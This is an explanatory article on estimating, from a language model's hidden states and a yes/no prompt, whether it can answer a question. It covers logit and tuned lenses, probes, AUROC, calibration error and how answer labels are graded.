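# Reading a language model's self-knowledge from its hidden layers with a yes/no question

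## What a yes/no readout is and where the idea comes from

A yes/no readout is a number that estimates how likely a language model is to answer a question correctly, taken before the model has written any of its answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a 52-billion-parameter model at the AI company Anthropic. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", the score was 18%. When the researchers pasted a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame above the same question, the score rose to 78%.

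If such a score is low, a system can look the answer up, pass the question to a larger model or decline, without first generating a wrong answer. Kadavath and colleagues trained the model to produce their score. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) compute one without any training. They ask the model whether it is capable of answering the question, "Yes" or "No", and measure how far it leans towards "Yes" at many points inside the network. Their final score, Internal Confidence, is a weighted average of those measurements.

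### Hidden states and two ways to read them

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's list using that list and the lists for earlier tokens. A hidden state is the list for one token after one layer. Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, the two open models in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (2025), each have 32 layers, and each of their hidden states has 4,096 numbers.

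In a 32-layer model, a 20-token question produces a grid of 640 hidden states, one for each layer at each token, before the model generates anything. Information moves only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. A hidden state at the fifth token therefore contains no information about the sixth, and only the hidden states at the last token draw on the whole prompt.

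In ordinary text generation, the model computes its next token from the grid cell at the last layer and last token. It multiplies that hidden state by the unembedding matrix, which holds one set of weights for every token in the vocabulary, and gets one score per token. A token with a higher score is more likely to come next. A prompted readout keeps only the scores for "Yes" and "No" and converts them into two probabilities, P(Yes) and P(No), that add up to 1. P(Yes) is 0.5 if the two scores tie and 0.73 if "Yes" scores one point higher. Researchers can also apply the same matrix to hidden states from earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens, and get a P(Yes) for every cell.

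The other way to read a hidden state is with a linear probe. The researcher ignores the vocabulary and fits a new set of weights, one for each number in the hidden state. The score is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight. The fitting can be simple. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) averages the hidden states of the questions a model got right, averages those of the questions it got wrong, and uses the difference between the two averages as the weights.

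A prompted readout is in effect a linear probe whose weights come ready-made from the vocabulary. When only two tokens are considered, P(Yes) depends only on the difference between the "Yes" and "No" scores, and that difference is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. Chen and colleagues also compare prompted readouts to linear probes. Whether the ready-made weights work as well as fitted ones has to be tested.

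### How to tell a good score from a bad one

Suppose a model answers six questions, three of them correctly, and a readout has scored each question beforehand.

| Question | Score | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | right |
| B | 0.90 | right |
| C | 0.85 | wrong |
| D | 0.80 | right |
| E | 0.70 | wrong |
| F | 0.60 | wrong |

The most common measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen question the model got right has a higher score than a randomly chosen question it got wrong. In the example, the model got A, B and D right and C, E and F wrong, which makes nine pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A and B each score higher than all three wrong answers, so those six pairs are in the right order. D scores higher than E and F but lower than C, which adds two more. Eight of the nine pairs are in the right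 order, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Some papers report AUROC as a percentage.

The same scores can also be read as probabilities. They average 0.80, but the model got only half the questions right. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures this mismatch. To compute it, we sort the scores into bins, find the gap between the average score and the accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. If A, B and C are in one bin, their average score is 0.90 and their accuracy is 0.67, a gap of 0.23. D, E and F have an average score of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.33, a gap of 0.37. The ECE is therefore 0.30, which is bad.

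Subtracting 0.30 from every score lowers the ECE to 0.07 but leaves the AUROC at 0.89, because the order of the scores doesn't change. Conversely, a readout that returned 0.5 for all six questions would put them in one bin and have no calibration error, but it would be useless for telling the questions apart.

This happens with real models. On TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions with short answers, Chen and colleagues report an AUROC of 71.9 for Internal Confidence on the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-14B, with an ECE of 26.5 (both as percentages). A plain average of P(Yes) over the grid ranks the questions less well, with an AUROC of 67.0, but its ECE is just 3.5. Internal Confidence is the better choice for deciding which questions to look up, because the cut-off can be set anywhere on the scale, but its high ECE is a problem if users see the score as a percentage. ECE also depends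 on the choice of bins. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) defines it with bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

Chen and colleagues also report the prediction rejection ratio, or PRR, which comes nearer to how people would use a score. Throw out the lowest-scoring question, then the next lowest, and watch the accuracy of what remains. In the example it starts at 50%, goes to 60% without F and 75% without E, dips to 67% when D (a right answer) goes, and then stays at 100%. The average of those six accuracies is 0.753. A perfect ordering would average 0.808 and a random one 0.5. PRR is the share of the possible improvement that the score achieves:

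PRR = (0.753 − 0.5) / (0.808 − 0.5) = 0.82

A PRR of 0 means the score does no better than rejecting answers at random. A negative value means that higher confidence goes with wrong answers, which *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) calls "perverse". Unlike AUROC, PRR also works when answers are better or worse by degrees, as in translation. However, some papers, including *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025), compute it over only the first half of the rejections, on the grounds that nobody would discard more than that in practice.

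### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath and colleagues worked with models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters and defined two scores, which differ in what they are about.

To compute P(True), the model first answers a question. It then receives a second prompt containing the question, its proposed answer, and a request to say whether that answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)". With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%. Adding twenty examples largely fixed the calibration. On short-answer tasks, it also helped to show the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them.

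P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model knows the answer, predicted from the question alone. To build the training data, Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each TriviaQA question 30 times with random sampling. If 20 of the answers were right, they put the question in the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They then added a small extra output to the model, called a value head, and trained the head and the entire model together to predict the label at the question's last token. They also tried having the model state its confidence in words, from 0% to 100%, but dropped this after seeing no major gains in early experiments.

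The table shows the AUROC of the 52-billion-parameter model. A question counts as known if more than half of the 30 answers were right. LAMBADA tests the ability to fill in a missing word in a story, and GSM8K consists of grade-school maths word problems.

| Tested on | Trained on TriviaQA only | Trained on all tasks except GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Mixed arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
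| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia carried over unevenly to other tasks, and calibration carried over less well than ranking. On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained model gave low scores to nearly every item.

The arithmetic figure is somewhat suspect. A score trained only on trivia sorted arithmetic questions better than it sorted trivia, probably because the arithmetic questions range from "What is 4 plus 9?" to "What is 622 * 363 - 596?" and differ obviously in difficulty. A predictor could do well on them by judging how hard each question is, without any information about the particular model.

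Kadavath and colleagues tested for this problem. They took two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different training text, and looked only at trivia questions that one got right and the other got wrong. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the 650 questions that only A could answer and 0.408 on the 826 that only B could answer. Model B's averages were 0.409 and 0.477. Each model's average was about 0.06 higher on the questions only it could answer, so the score does contain some information specific to the model, but not very much.

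They also swapped the models during training. Training that started from B predicted B's successes better than training that started from A (AUROC 0.872 against 0.846), but the starting model made no difference when predicting A's successes (0.863 either way).

The 2022 models were proprietary and the paper came with no code, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues point out. Later groups reproduced the idea on models that anyone can download, mostly with a lighter method that leaves the model unchanged and fits a small probe to its hidden states. *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) reports that a single linear layer, reading the last token of a question, could predict whether several models would answer correctly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did the same on open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their probe, trained on trivia, transferred to other factual questions but failed on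 GSM8K. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, used a probe to estimate how much a model knows about a given person or thing, and *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) extends the approach to programming.

A linear probe on a frozen model can only pick up information that was already there. Kadavath and colleagues instead retrained all of the model's weights, so their AUROCs show that a model can learn to predict its own successes.

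### Three things called self-knowledge

Papers in this area use "self-knowledge" for at least three different things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The most modest claim is that a probe can predict whether the model will succeed. If the probe reaches a high AUROC, the hidden states carry information that correlates with whether the model's answers are correct. But the researcher makes the prediction, and the model may not use this information at all.

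Saying in words whether it knows an answer is a separate ability for a model. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answers. The replies of Google's Gemini 3 Flash matched its performance 90.7% of the time, but it got 92.7% of the questions right, so answering "Yes" every time would have matched more often. The same was true of the other two commercial models in the study, OpenAI's GPT 5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

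Park and colleagues therefore prefer a measure called d′, which compares how often a model replies "Yes" on questions it gets right and on questions it gets wrong. A d′ of 0 is chance and 1 is moderate. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.68 and the other two about 0.95, so their replies carried some information about whether they were right. GPT 5.2 was right 88% of the time when it replied "Yes" and 54% of the time when it replied "No". Small open models scored lower, from 0.04 for Gemma3 4B to 0.64 for Qwen2.5 7B. Asking for confidence as a number has problems too. According to the research that *Don't Ask* (2026) reviews, the numbers cluster in a narrow high range and track the model's token probabilities only weakly to moderately.

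P(Yes) falls somewhere between what a model predicts and what it says. The prompt asks for a word, but the researcher measures the probability the model gives to "Yes" and doesn't need the reply itself. This probability can carry more information than the reply, since a model that replies "Yes" to every question may still give that word a higher probability for some questions than for others.

The most demanding sense is introspection, or access to one's own internal states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for it. The model's report must depend on something in its hidden states that nobody could work out from the input alone, a condition called privileged access. The report must also come from a representation that is about another representation, as "my answer was a guess" is about the answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language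 Models* (2026) also requires the model to register the fact internally before or while reporting it, so that the fact doesn't first appear in the report.

Reading a hidden state from outside meets neither of the conditions that Singh and colleagues set. They compare it to sentiment analysis, which also reads hidden states but which nobody takes as proof that a model introspects. They also re-ran an experiment in which models had learned to predict labels computed from their own hidden states. Simple classifiers that saw only the input text's initial embeddings, before any layer had processed them, did as well as the models, so the text was enough to recover the labels. P(Yes) is open to the same objection, because a hidden state that encodes how obscure a question is would also produce a respectable AUROC.

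## Deciding which questions the model can answer

To measure how well a readout works, researchers must first sort questions into those the model can answer and those it can't. A question is answerable if one particular model answers it correctly under a stated procedure for producing and grading answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that 29.0% of Mistral-7B's TriviaQA answers were correct when graded by word overlap with the reference answer, but 64.8% of the same answers were correct when graded by a language model. More than a third of the questions therefore get a different label depending on the grader, and a readout that predicts one set of labels well may predict the other badly.

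Chen and colleagues labeled 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, 10,000 from SciQ (school science) and 5,000 from GSM8K. They had to decide how many answers to collect per question, how to grade them, and what to count as a solution to a maths problem. Other groups have made different choices.

### One answer or many

Chen and colleagues have the model answer each question once with greedy decoding, taking the most probable token at every step. If the answer is right, they label the question answerable. They chose this rule because it takes little compute and gives the same result every time. They acknowledge that another decoding method might produce a right answer that greedy decoding misses, and they call their label a heuristic indicator of what the model knows. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also use a single greedy answer, and they list this as a limitation because it ignores how much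 a model's answers vary.

The alternative is to sample many answers and count the correct ones, as Kadavath and colleagues did with 30 answers per question. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes a variant that samples 20 answers and gives the question the label most of them have.

Greedy and majority labels can disagree. Suppose the answer is a single token, and a model gives the right answer a probability of 40% and each of four wrong answers 15%. Greedy decoding picks the right answer, so the greedy label is "answerable". But about 60% of sampled answers will be wrong, so the majority label will probably be "unanswerable".

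A success rate distinguishes 16 right answers out of 30 from 30 out of 30, which neither yes/no label does. Collecting it takes 30 times as much compute as the greedy label, and it is still an estimate. For example, 20 right answers out of 30 give a rate of 67%, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The greedy label is the one to use for predicting whether a system that answers greedily will be correct, but the success rate is better for claims about what a model knows, because it shows whether the model gives the right answer consistently or only slightly more often than not.

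### Word overlap or a judging model

For TriviaQA and SciQ, Chen and colleagues count an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference answer is above 0.3. ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. Call its length LCS (longest common subsequence). In the usual version, precision is LCS divided by the number of words in the model's answer, recall is LCS divided by the number of words in the reference, and the score combines them:

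ROUGE-L = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*The Illusion of Progress* gives examples of short answers that this rule gets wrong. The scores below follow from the formula.

| Question | Reference | Model's answer | ROUGE-L | Label at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When was *Pride and Prejudice* written? | 1813 | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813. | 0.15 | wrong |
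| What is one thing a topographic map shows? | Relief | Elevation | 0 | wrong |
| How many episodes does season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy* have? | 24 episodes | 23 episodes | 0.50 | right |

The *Pride and Prejudice* answer fails because it is long. It contains the one-word reference, so its recall is 1, but its precision is only 1/12. When the reference is one word, an n-word answer that contains it scores 2/(n + 1), so it passes only if it has five words or fewer.

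The 0.3 threshold is a convention. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) traces it to a 2023 paper by Kuhn and colleagues and warns that the right threshold may depend on the model and the dataset. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) compared several graders with human judgments of 100 TriviaQA answers from Llama 3.1 8B. ROUGE-L was a mediocre grader at a threshold of 0.3 but a good one at 0.1. The formula suggests that this is because a one-word answer can pass at 0.1 even in a sentence of up to 18 words.

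How much this affects Chen and colleagues' labels depends on how briefly their models answered. When the Mistral prompt in *The Illusion of Progress* included five examples of brief answers, accuracy by ROUGE-L rose from 29.0% to 53.8%, while accuracy by the judging model rose only from 64.8% to 69.7%. Much of the original disagreement between the two measures therefore came from wordy answers. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found both ROUGE-L and judging models suitable for short answers, but in a small check where one person compared 50 pairs of answers per dataset.

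A judging model receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and decides whether the two answers match. This handles paraphrases and full sentences much better. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports that the judge disagreed with a human on only one of 100 manually checked outputs. In *The Illusion of Progress*, three people graded 200 answers, chosen to include many on which ROUGE-L and the judge conflicted. The judge's agreement score with the human graders was 0.72, against 0.14 for ROUGE-L. Because the sample included so many conflicts, these two scores don't show how often either method errs on ordinary answers.

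The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that judging models have their own biases and cost more to run. As a precaution, *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* labels the training questions with one judge and the test questions with another, so that a probe that has learned the first judge's biases gains little from them in the test.

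Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation. Of the 61 that graded answers automatically, only 14 compared the grader with human judgment.

### How grading errors change the AUROC

Random grading mistakes make every readout look a bit worse than it is, but real graders make systematic mistakes, which can also make a score look better. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) show in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that this happens when the score and the grader share a bias, such as one related to answer length. In an extreme case, predicting errors in the Mistral answers on TriviaQA from answer length alone gives an AUROC of 0.929 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.673 with the judge's labels.

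A probe trained on ROUGE-L labels could learn to recognise questions that tend to get longer answers. It would then partly predict the answer's length, even though it can't measure that length before the answer exists.

Grading errors can also hide real differences between readouts. On the TriviaQA answers that Ilia and Aziz graded by hand, the best of seven confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.92 and the worst had 0.69. With mediocre automatic graders, the best score's AUROC fell by 0.22 on average and the worst score's by only 0.05. A small gap between two readouts is therefore weak evidence that they are equally good unless someone has checked the labels.

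### Whether the model may work the problem out

Word overlap doesn't work for GSM8K, where the answer is a number at the end of a calculation. Chen and colleagues have another model, Mistral-Large, judge both the reasoning steps and the final answer. They count a correct answer with a faulty step as a failure because they want to exclude solutions that reach the right number by chance.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compare the model's answer with the reference answer. They don't use prompts designed for reasoning, even for DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B, which was trained to reason at length before answering. Their models' accuracy on GSM8K ranges from 10.7% to 44.3%. With room to write out the steps, the same model could probably solve some of the problems they label as unanswerable.

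The readout has to predict something different for each of the two labels. If the model answers with little or no working, the readout predicts whether it can produce the number more or less immediately, whereas if the model works through the problem first, the readout has to predict the outcome of a calculation that hasn't started. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that a probe trained on trivia fails on GSM8K, but this result applies to the way the model answered in their experiments and may not hold for a model that reasons first.

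### Questions nobody can answer

Some questions have no settled answer, however much the model knows. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the data, while epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge. More training could teach a model when an obscure politician was born, but it couldn't settle which of two people with the same name a question is about.

Chen and colleagues focus on epistemic uncertainty. They chose datasets with clear-cut answers and treat any remaining ambiguity as negligible. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* instead asks models to distinguish uncertainty in the data from uncertainty in the model, with a separate label for each.

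The difference matters because the SelfAware dataset, a well-known test of self-knowledge, uses "unanswerable" in the other sense. Its unanswerable questions are philosophical or subjective, such as "What is a happy life?" and "Do you like to go to the mountains?" The dataset tests whether a model can distinguish them from ordinary questions.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, object that this task is reading comprehension and has nothing to do with what the model knows. The question about mountains has the same label for a model with 1 billion parameters, a model with 70 billion and a human, however much each knows about mountains. A person could sort the questions correctly by reading them carefully, without using their own knowledge.

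The objection is sound for self-knowledge. A system that recognises such questions may still be useful, since it can avoid inventing an opinion or a fact. But a readout that does well on SelfAware could fail completely at identifying which politicians' birth years a model has learned. Labels based on a model's own answers, by contrast, change with the model. On Mintaka, a dataset of factual questions, Llama-3-8B answered 55% correctly and Llama-3-70B answered 62%.

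### Faults in the questions and reference answers

Even with labels that depend on the model, the dataset can cause trouble. Seo and colleagues describe several ways in which it does so.

Incomplete reference answers produce wrong labels. One question in the dataset ParaRel is what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in, and the only accepted answer is "physics". He also worked in mathematics and medicine, so a model that answers "mathematics" is right but gets marked wrong. In SimpleQuestions, one question is the name of a TV action show, and the listed answer is *Genji Tsushin Agedama*. A probe trained on such labels can learn that the model usually gets questions about fields of work wrong. A prompted readout isn't trained on the labels, but they still lower its score, because a high P(Yes) for the Bernoulli question counts as a mistake. Writing questions that have only one answer avoids these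 errors. Mintaka's questions include extra details for this purpose. For example, a question about who directed a film also names the university the director attended.

Error rates that differ by domain are a subtler problem, because each label may be correct. In ParaRel, the share of questions that Llama-3-8B gets right is close to 0 in some domains and close to 1 in others, so a probe can reach a high AUROC just by recognising the domain. Seo and colleagues imagine a model that is weak on history but can answer questions about Abraham Lincoln. A probe that relies on the domain would predict failure on all of those questions. Domain is still a legitimate clue for deciding which questions to look up, provided that future questions resemble the old ones, but it isn't evidence of self-knowledge. Seo and colleagues propose a measure called AQE, which estimates how much such clues contribute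 by predicting the model's success from the question alone.

Question formats that make guessing easy can cause lucky guesses to be labelled as knowledge. Llama-3-8B answered 73% of Mintaka's yes/no questions correctly, compared with 55% of those asking for a person, place or thing and 40% of those asking for a number. If the model guessed at random whenever it didn't know a yes/no answer, it would need to know only 46% of the answers to score 73%, and the other 27 points would come from lucky guesses. A probe can also exploit the format by giving every yes/no question a high score. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoid multiple-choice questions for this reason, and Seo and colleagues remove yes/no questions from Mintaka in one version of their tests.

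### What to record

Two studies can both report an AUROC for "TriviaQA, Llama 8B" and still have measured different things. To compare them, a reader needs to know:

- the exact model and the prompt it answered, including any worked examples and whether it could reason first;
- whether each label comes from a greedy answer or from samples, and in the case of samples, how many, at what temperature and with what cut-off;
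- the grader, with its threshold or its prompt, and how often it agreed with people on a sample of these answers (Ilia and Aziz could tell good graders from bad ones with 100);
- what happened to refusals;
- which questions the researchers removed, and whether the training and test questions share domains and formats;
- the share of questions that ended up answerable.

Refusals can make up a large part of the data. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer 692 of 3,610 questions from Google searches when its prompt included examples, and 139 when it didn't. The paper counted refusals as errors, as did Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. That is reasonable for predicting right answers, but researchers studying false answers might want to leave refusals out.

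Readers need the share of answerable questions to interpret a calibration error. For the Mistral answers at the start of this section, a readout with an average score of 0.65 could be almost perfectly calibrated against the judge's labels, but its ECE against the ROUGE-L labels would be at least 0.36. If researchers also publish the model's answers, others can regrade them to see how much of such a gap comes from the grader.

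## Asking the question and reading "yes" at any layer

Chen and colleagues give each labeled question a score, Internal Confidence, which takes a single pass through the network to compute. On TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-14B, P(True), which needs a finished answer to judge, took 113 times as long.

### From the prompt to P(Yes)

Chen and colleagues use the same template in all their experiments. In it, they describe the model as an assistant that assesses whether it can respond accurately, and tell it to reply "Yes" or "No" to "indicate whether you are capable of answering the following question". Worked examples come next, and the question comes last. Their method section also gives a shorter wording, with the question in the middle and "Answer Yes or No:" at the end.

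To get P(Yes) from such a prompt, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Run the whole prompt through the model once and store the hidden states.
2. Pick one layer and one token position, and take the hidden state there.
3. Multiply each number in the hidden state by the matching number in the "Yes" row of the unembedding matrix and add up the products. Call the total y. Do the same with the "No" row to get n.
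4. Turn the two totals into probabilities with a softmax, which raises e (about 2.718) to each total and divides by the sum.

P(Yes) = e^y / (e^y + e^n)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hidden state is (2, −1, 3), the "Yes" row is (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) and the "No" row is (0.3, 0.6, 0.2). A real hidden state has several thousand entries.

y = 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.0

n = 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.2 = 0.6

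P(Yes) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.82) = 0.80

P(Yes) doesn't depend on the scores of any words other than "Yes" and "No". Suppose the word "The" has a score of 5.0 in the same place. In a softmax over all three words, "The" gets 94%, "Yes" 5% and "No" 1%. The model would almost certainly start its reply with "The", but P(Yes) would still be 0.80.

### The logit lens at earlier layers

When applied at any layer before the last, this calculation is called the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The lens can work because each layer adds its output to the hidden state instead of replacing it. The hidden state after layer 20, for example, is therefore an unfinished version of the last one and may already contain part of what will become a "Yes".

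Reading P(Yes) at a layer before the last may also mislead. Training rewards only the last layer's prediction, so layer 20, for example, doesn't have to store information in a form the unembedding matrix can read. It could store the information in a different form that later layers convert, and P(Yes) at layer 20 would then look uninformative even though the information was there.

The middle layers often don't yield a usable answer. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) asked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters whether news articles were real or fake, with the answers marked A and B, and applied the lens at every layer. In the middle layers, the top-scoring token was often an ordinary word, and accuracy stayed near zero until about layer 22 of 32. Guessing between A and B would have given about 50%, so accuracy was near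 zero because neither letter was on top, not because the models favoured the wrong one.

A score restricted to two words hides this problem, because it gives a number at layer 5 just as it does at layer 30. The score can still help rank questions, since "Yes" may rise relative to "No" for answerable questions many layers before either becomes the top-ranked word. But a P(Yes) of 0.80 in a middle layer doesn't mean the model is 80% likely to reply "Yes".

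In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied when a model settles on its final answer while it is still writing out its reasoning. They counted it as settled once the lens gave the correct answer's token a probability above 30%. They compared the lens with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into a different prompt and has the model put it into words. The two methods agreed on about 75% of reasoning steps, both halfway up the network and at the last layer. In nearly all the other cases, Patchscopes detected an answer that the lens had missed. This suggests that the lens is conservative, at least when the researcher looks for one particular word among the whole vocabulary. P(Yes) lacks that safeguard because it compares only two words, so one of them always gets at least half the probability.

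### The tuned lens

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a learned translation for each layer. It multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix A, adds a list of constants b, and then carries on like the logit lens:

scores = unembedding matrix × normalise(A × h + b)

(Normalising is a rescaling step, explained in the next part.) Researchers fit A and b by running ordinary text through the model and adjusting both until the layer's predictions match the last layer's as closely as possible. They don't need to know which questions the model can answer. The drawback is that this takes many weights. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, each matrix has 16.8 million, so 32 layers need more than 500 million. Researchers also have to fit a new A and b for each layer of every new model.

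In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on whether this is worth the effort. They trained classifiers to predict whether a model's answer was correct, using features from every layer, such as how spread out the layer's predictions were and how highly it ranked the word the model went on to write. They computed these features separately with each lens for the three of their six models that had a public tuned lens.

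| Model | TriviaQA, logit lens | TriviaQA, tuned lens | MMLU, logit lens | MMLU, tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.798 | 0.770 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.847 | 0.846 | 0.771 | 0.752 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.835 | 0.829 | 0.767 | 0.760 |

The figures are AUROCs, and MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The tuned lens was slightly worse every time. When Liu and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each layer, neither lens was consistently better. They suggest that the tuned lens's translation only rescales and shifts the hidden states, which adds no information. Li and colleagues also found little difference between the lenses, which gave the same result at least 99.2% of the time when used to test whether a model's answer had settled.

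Neither result settles whether the tuned lens's translation would help P(Yes). Liu and colleagues' classifiers were trained on labelled answers to use each layer's features, so they could make up for a badly aligned lens. P(Yes) has no trained classifier to do this, so a translation might help it more. But the tuned lens is trained to imitate the last layer. If a middle layer separated answerable questions better than the last layer does, the translation could remove that advantage.

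### Choices that change the score

A model normalises its last hidden state before multiplying it by the unembedding matrix. Many recent models do this by dividing the hidden state by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplying each entry by a learned weight. Li and colleagues; Singh, Goyal and Sharma; and Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, apply the same step at earlier layers. Chen and colleagues give a formula that multiplies the hidden state by the matrix with no normalisation step.

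Normalising the hidden state can change how questions rank, and therefore the AUROC, as well as the scale. The hidden state in the example, (2, −1, 3), has a root mean square of 2.16. If the learned weights are all 1, normalising shrinks the gap between "Yes" and "No" from 1.4 to 0.65, and P(Yes) drops from 0.80 to 0.66. Suppose a second question has a gap of 1.0 and a hidden state with a root mean square of 1. Its P(Yes) is 0.73 either way, so it ranks below the first question without normalisation and above it with normalisation.

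Some models also apply soft-capping, which squeezes extreme scores into a fixed range. Li and colleagues report that this distorted part of their results for Google's Gemma 3 27B.

**Spelling variants.** A vocabulary usually has separate tokens for "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a space in front. Lederman and Mahowald add up the probabilities of these variants and, for the Chinese model Qwen, of the Chinese equivalents. Chen and colleagues' formula has one row for "Yes" and one for "No". The example shows how much this can matter if the other variants have these scores:

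| Variant | "Yes" score | "No" score |
|---|---|---|
| Capital letter | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Small letter | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Capital letter after a space | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Using the first row alone gives a P(Yes) of 0.80, while pooling all six tokens gives 0.61. The variant a model tends to produce also depends on the prompt. After "Answer Yes or No:" it would normally begin with a space, but at the start of a new chat turn it wouldn't. A researcher who reads only one variant should therefore check that it is the likely one in that position.

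Chen and colleagues read only the tokens after the question, so that the model has processed all of it. In their shorter wording, these include ordinary words such as "Answer Yes or No:". In their full template, only the tokens added by the chat format follow the question: a marker that closes the user's turn and a few tokens that open the assistant's. Within each wording, these tokens are the same for every question, so any difference between two questions' hidden states at one of these positions must come from what the model has carried forward from the questions.

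Without the chat format, the full template would end with the question, so the last token would be different. The most likely next word might then be the start of an answer to the question, with "Yes" and "No" much less likely. Singh, Goyal and Sharma avoid this by placing the article first and ending their prompt with "Answer:".

Chen and colleagues put pairs of examples in the prompt, each with one positive and one negative. They varied the number of pairs from one to five and measured the AUROC of Internal Confidence. With Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, it stayed fairly stable and rose slightly as they added pairs. With Microsoft's smaller Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters), it fluctuated more, especially on TriviaQA. They conclude that the method works well even without examples, but their comparison starts at one pair. The method should also be tested with no examples, since Kadavath and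 colleagues found that P(True) was poorly calibrated until they added them. Although the method needs no training, the examples require some labels, because somebody has to know at least one question the model can answer and one it can't.

### The lean towards "yes"

A model may favour "Yes" whatever the question is. The effect on the score depends on whether this bias is the same for every question.

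Suppose that the "Yes" score minus the "No" score is −1, 0 and 1 for three questions, and that the resulting P(Yes) values of 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73 are well calibrated. A constant lean toward "Yes" that adds 3 to each difference raises these values to 0.88, 0.95 and 0.98. Their order stays the same, and so does the AUROC, but they are no longer well calibrated. A small set of labelled questions is enough to estimate the constant and subtract it.

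If the lean varies between questions, it can change their order. For example, if only the second question mentions a famous person and this adds 3 to its gap, its P(Yes) rises to 0.95, above the third question's 0.73. Subtracting a constant can't restore the order, so both the AUROC and the calibration get worse.

Chen and colleagues' results seem to include examples of both. They tested P(Yes) at the last layer and last token on three difficult datasets. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, MuSiQue has questions that require combining several facts, and TruthfulQA asks about things people commonly get wrong.

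| Model | SimpleQA AUROC | SimpleQA ECE | MuSiQue AUROC | MuSiQue ECE | TruthfulQA AUROC | TruthfulQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0.613 | 0.188 | 0.654 | 0.095 | 0.396 | 0.271 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.536 | 0.789 | 0.641 | 0.745 | 0.433 | 0.557 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.556 | 0.355 | 0.577 | 0.224 | 0.426 | 0.534 |

On MuSiQue, Phi-3 and Llama rank the questions about equally well, but Llama's calibration error is nearly eight times as large. Since these questions are hard for a model of Llama's size, the error is almost certainly overconfidence, with P(Yes) close to 1 for most questions. Much of Llama's bias toward "yes" is probably constant across questions, so subtracting it would make the scores much better calibrated without improving the ranking.

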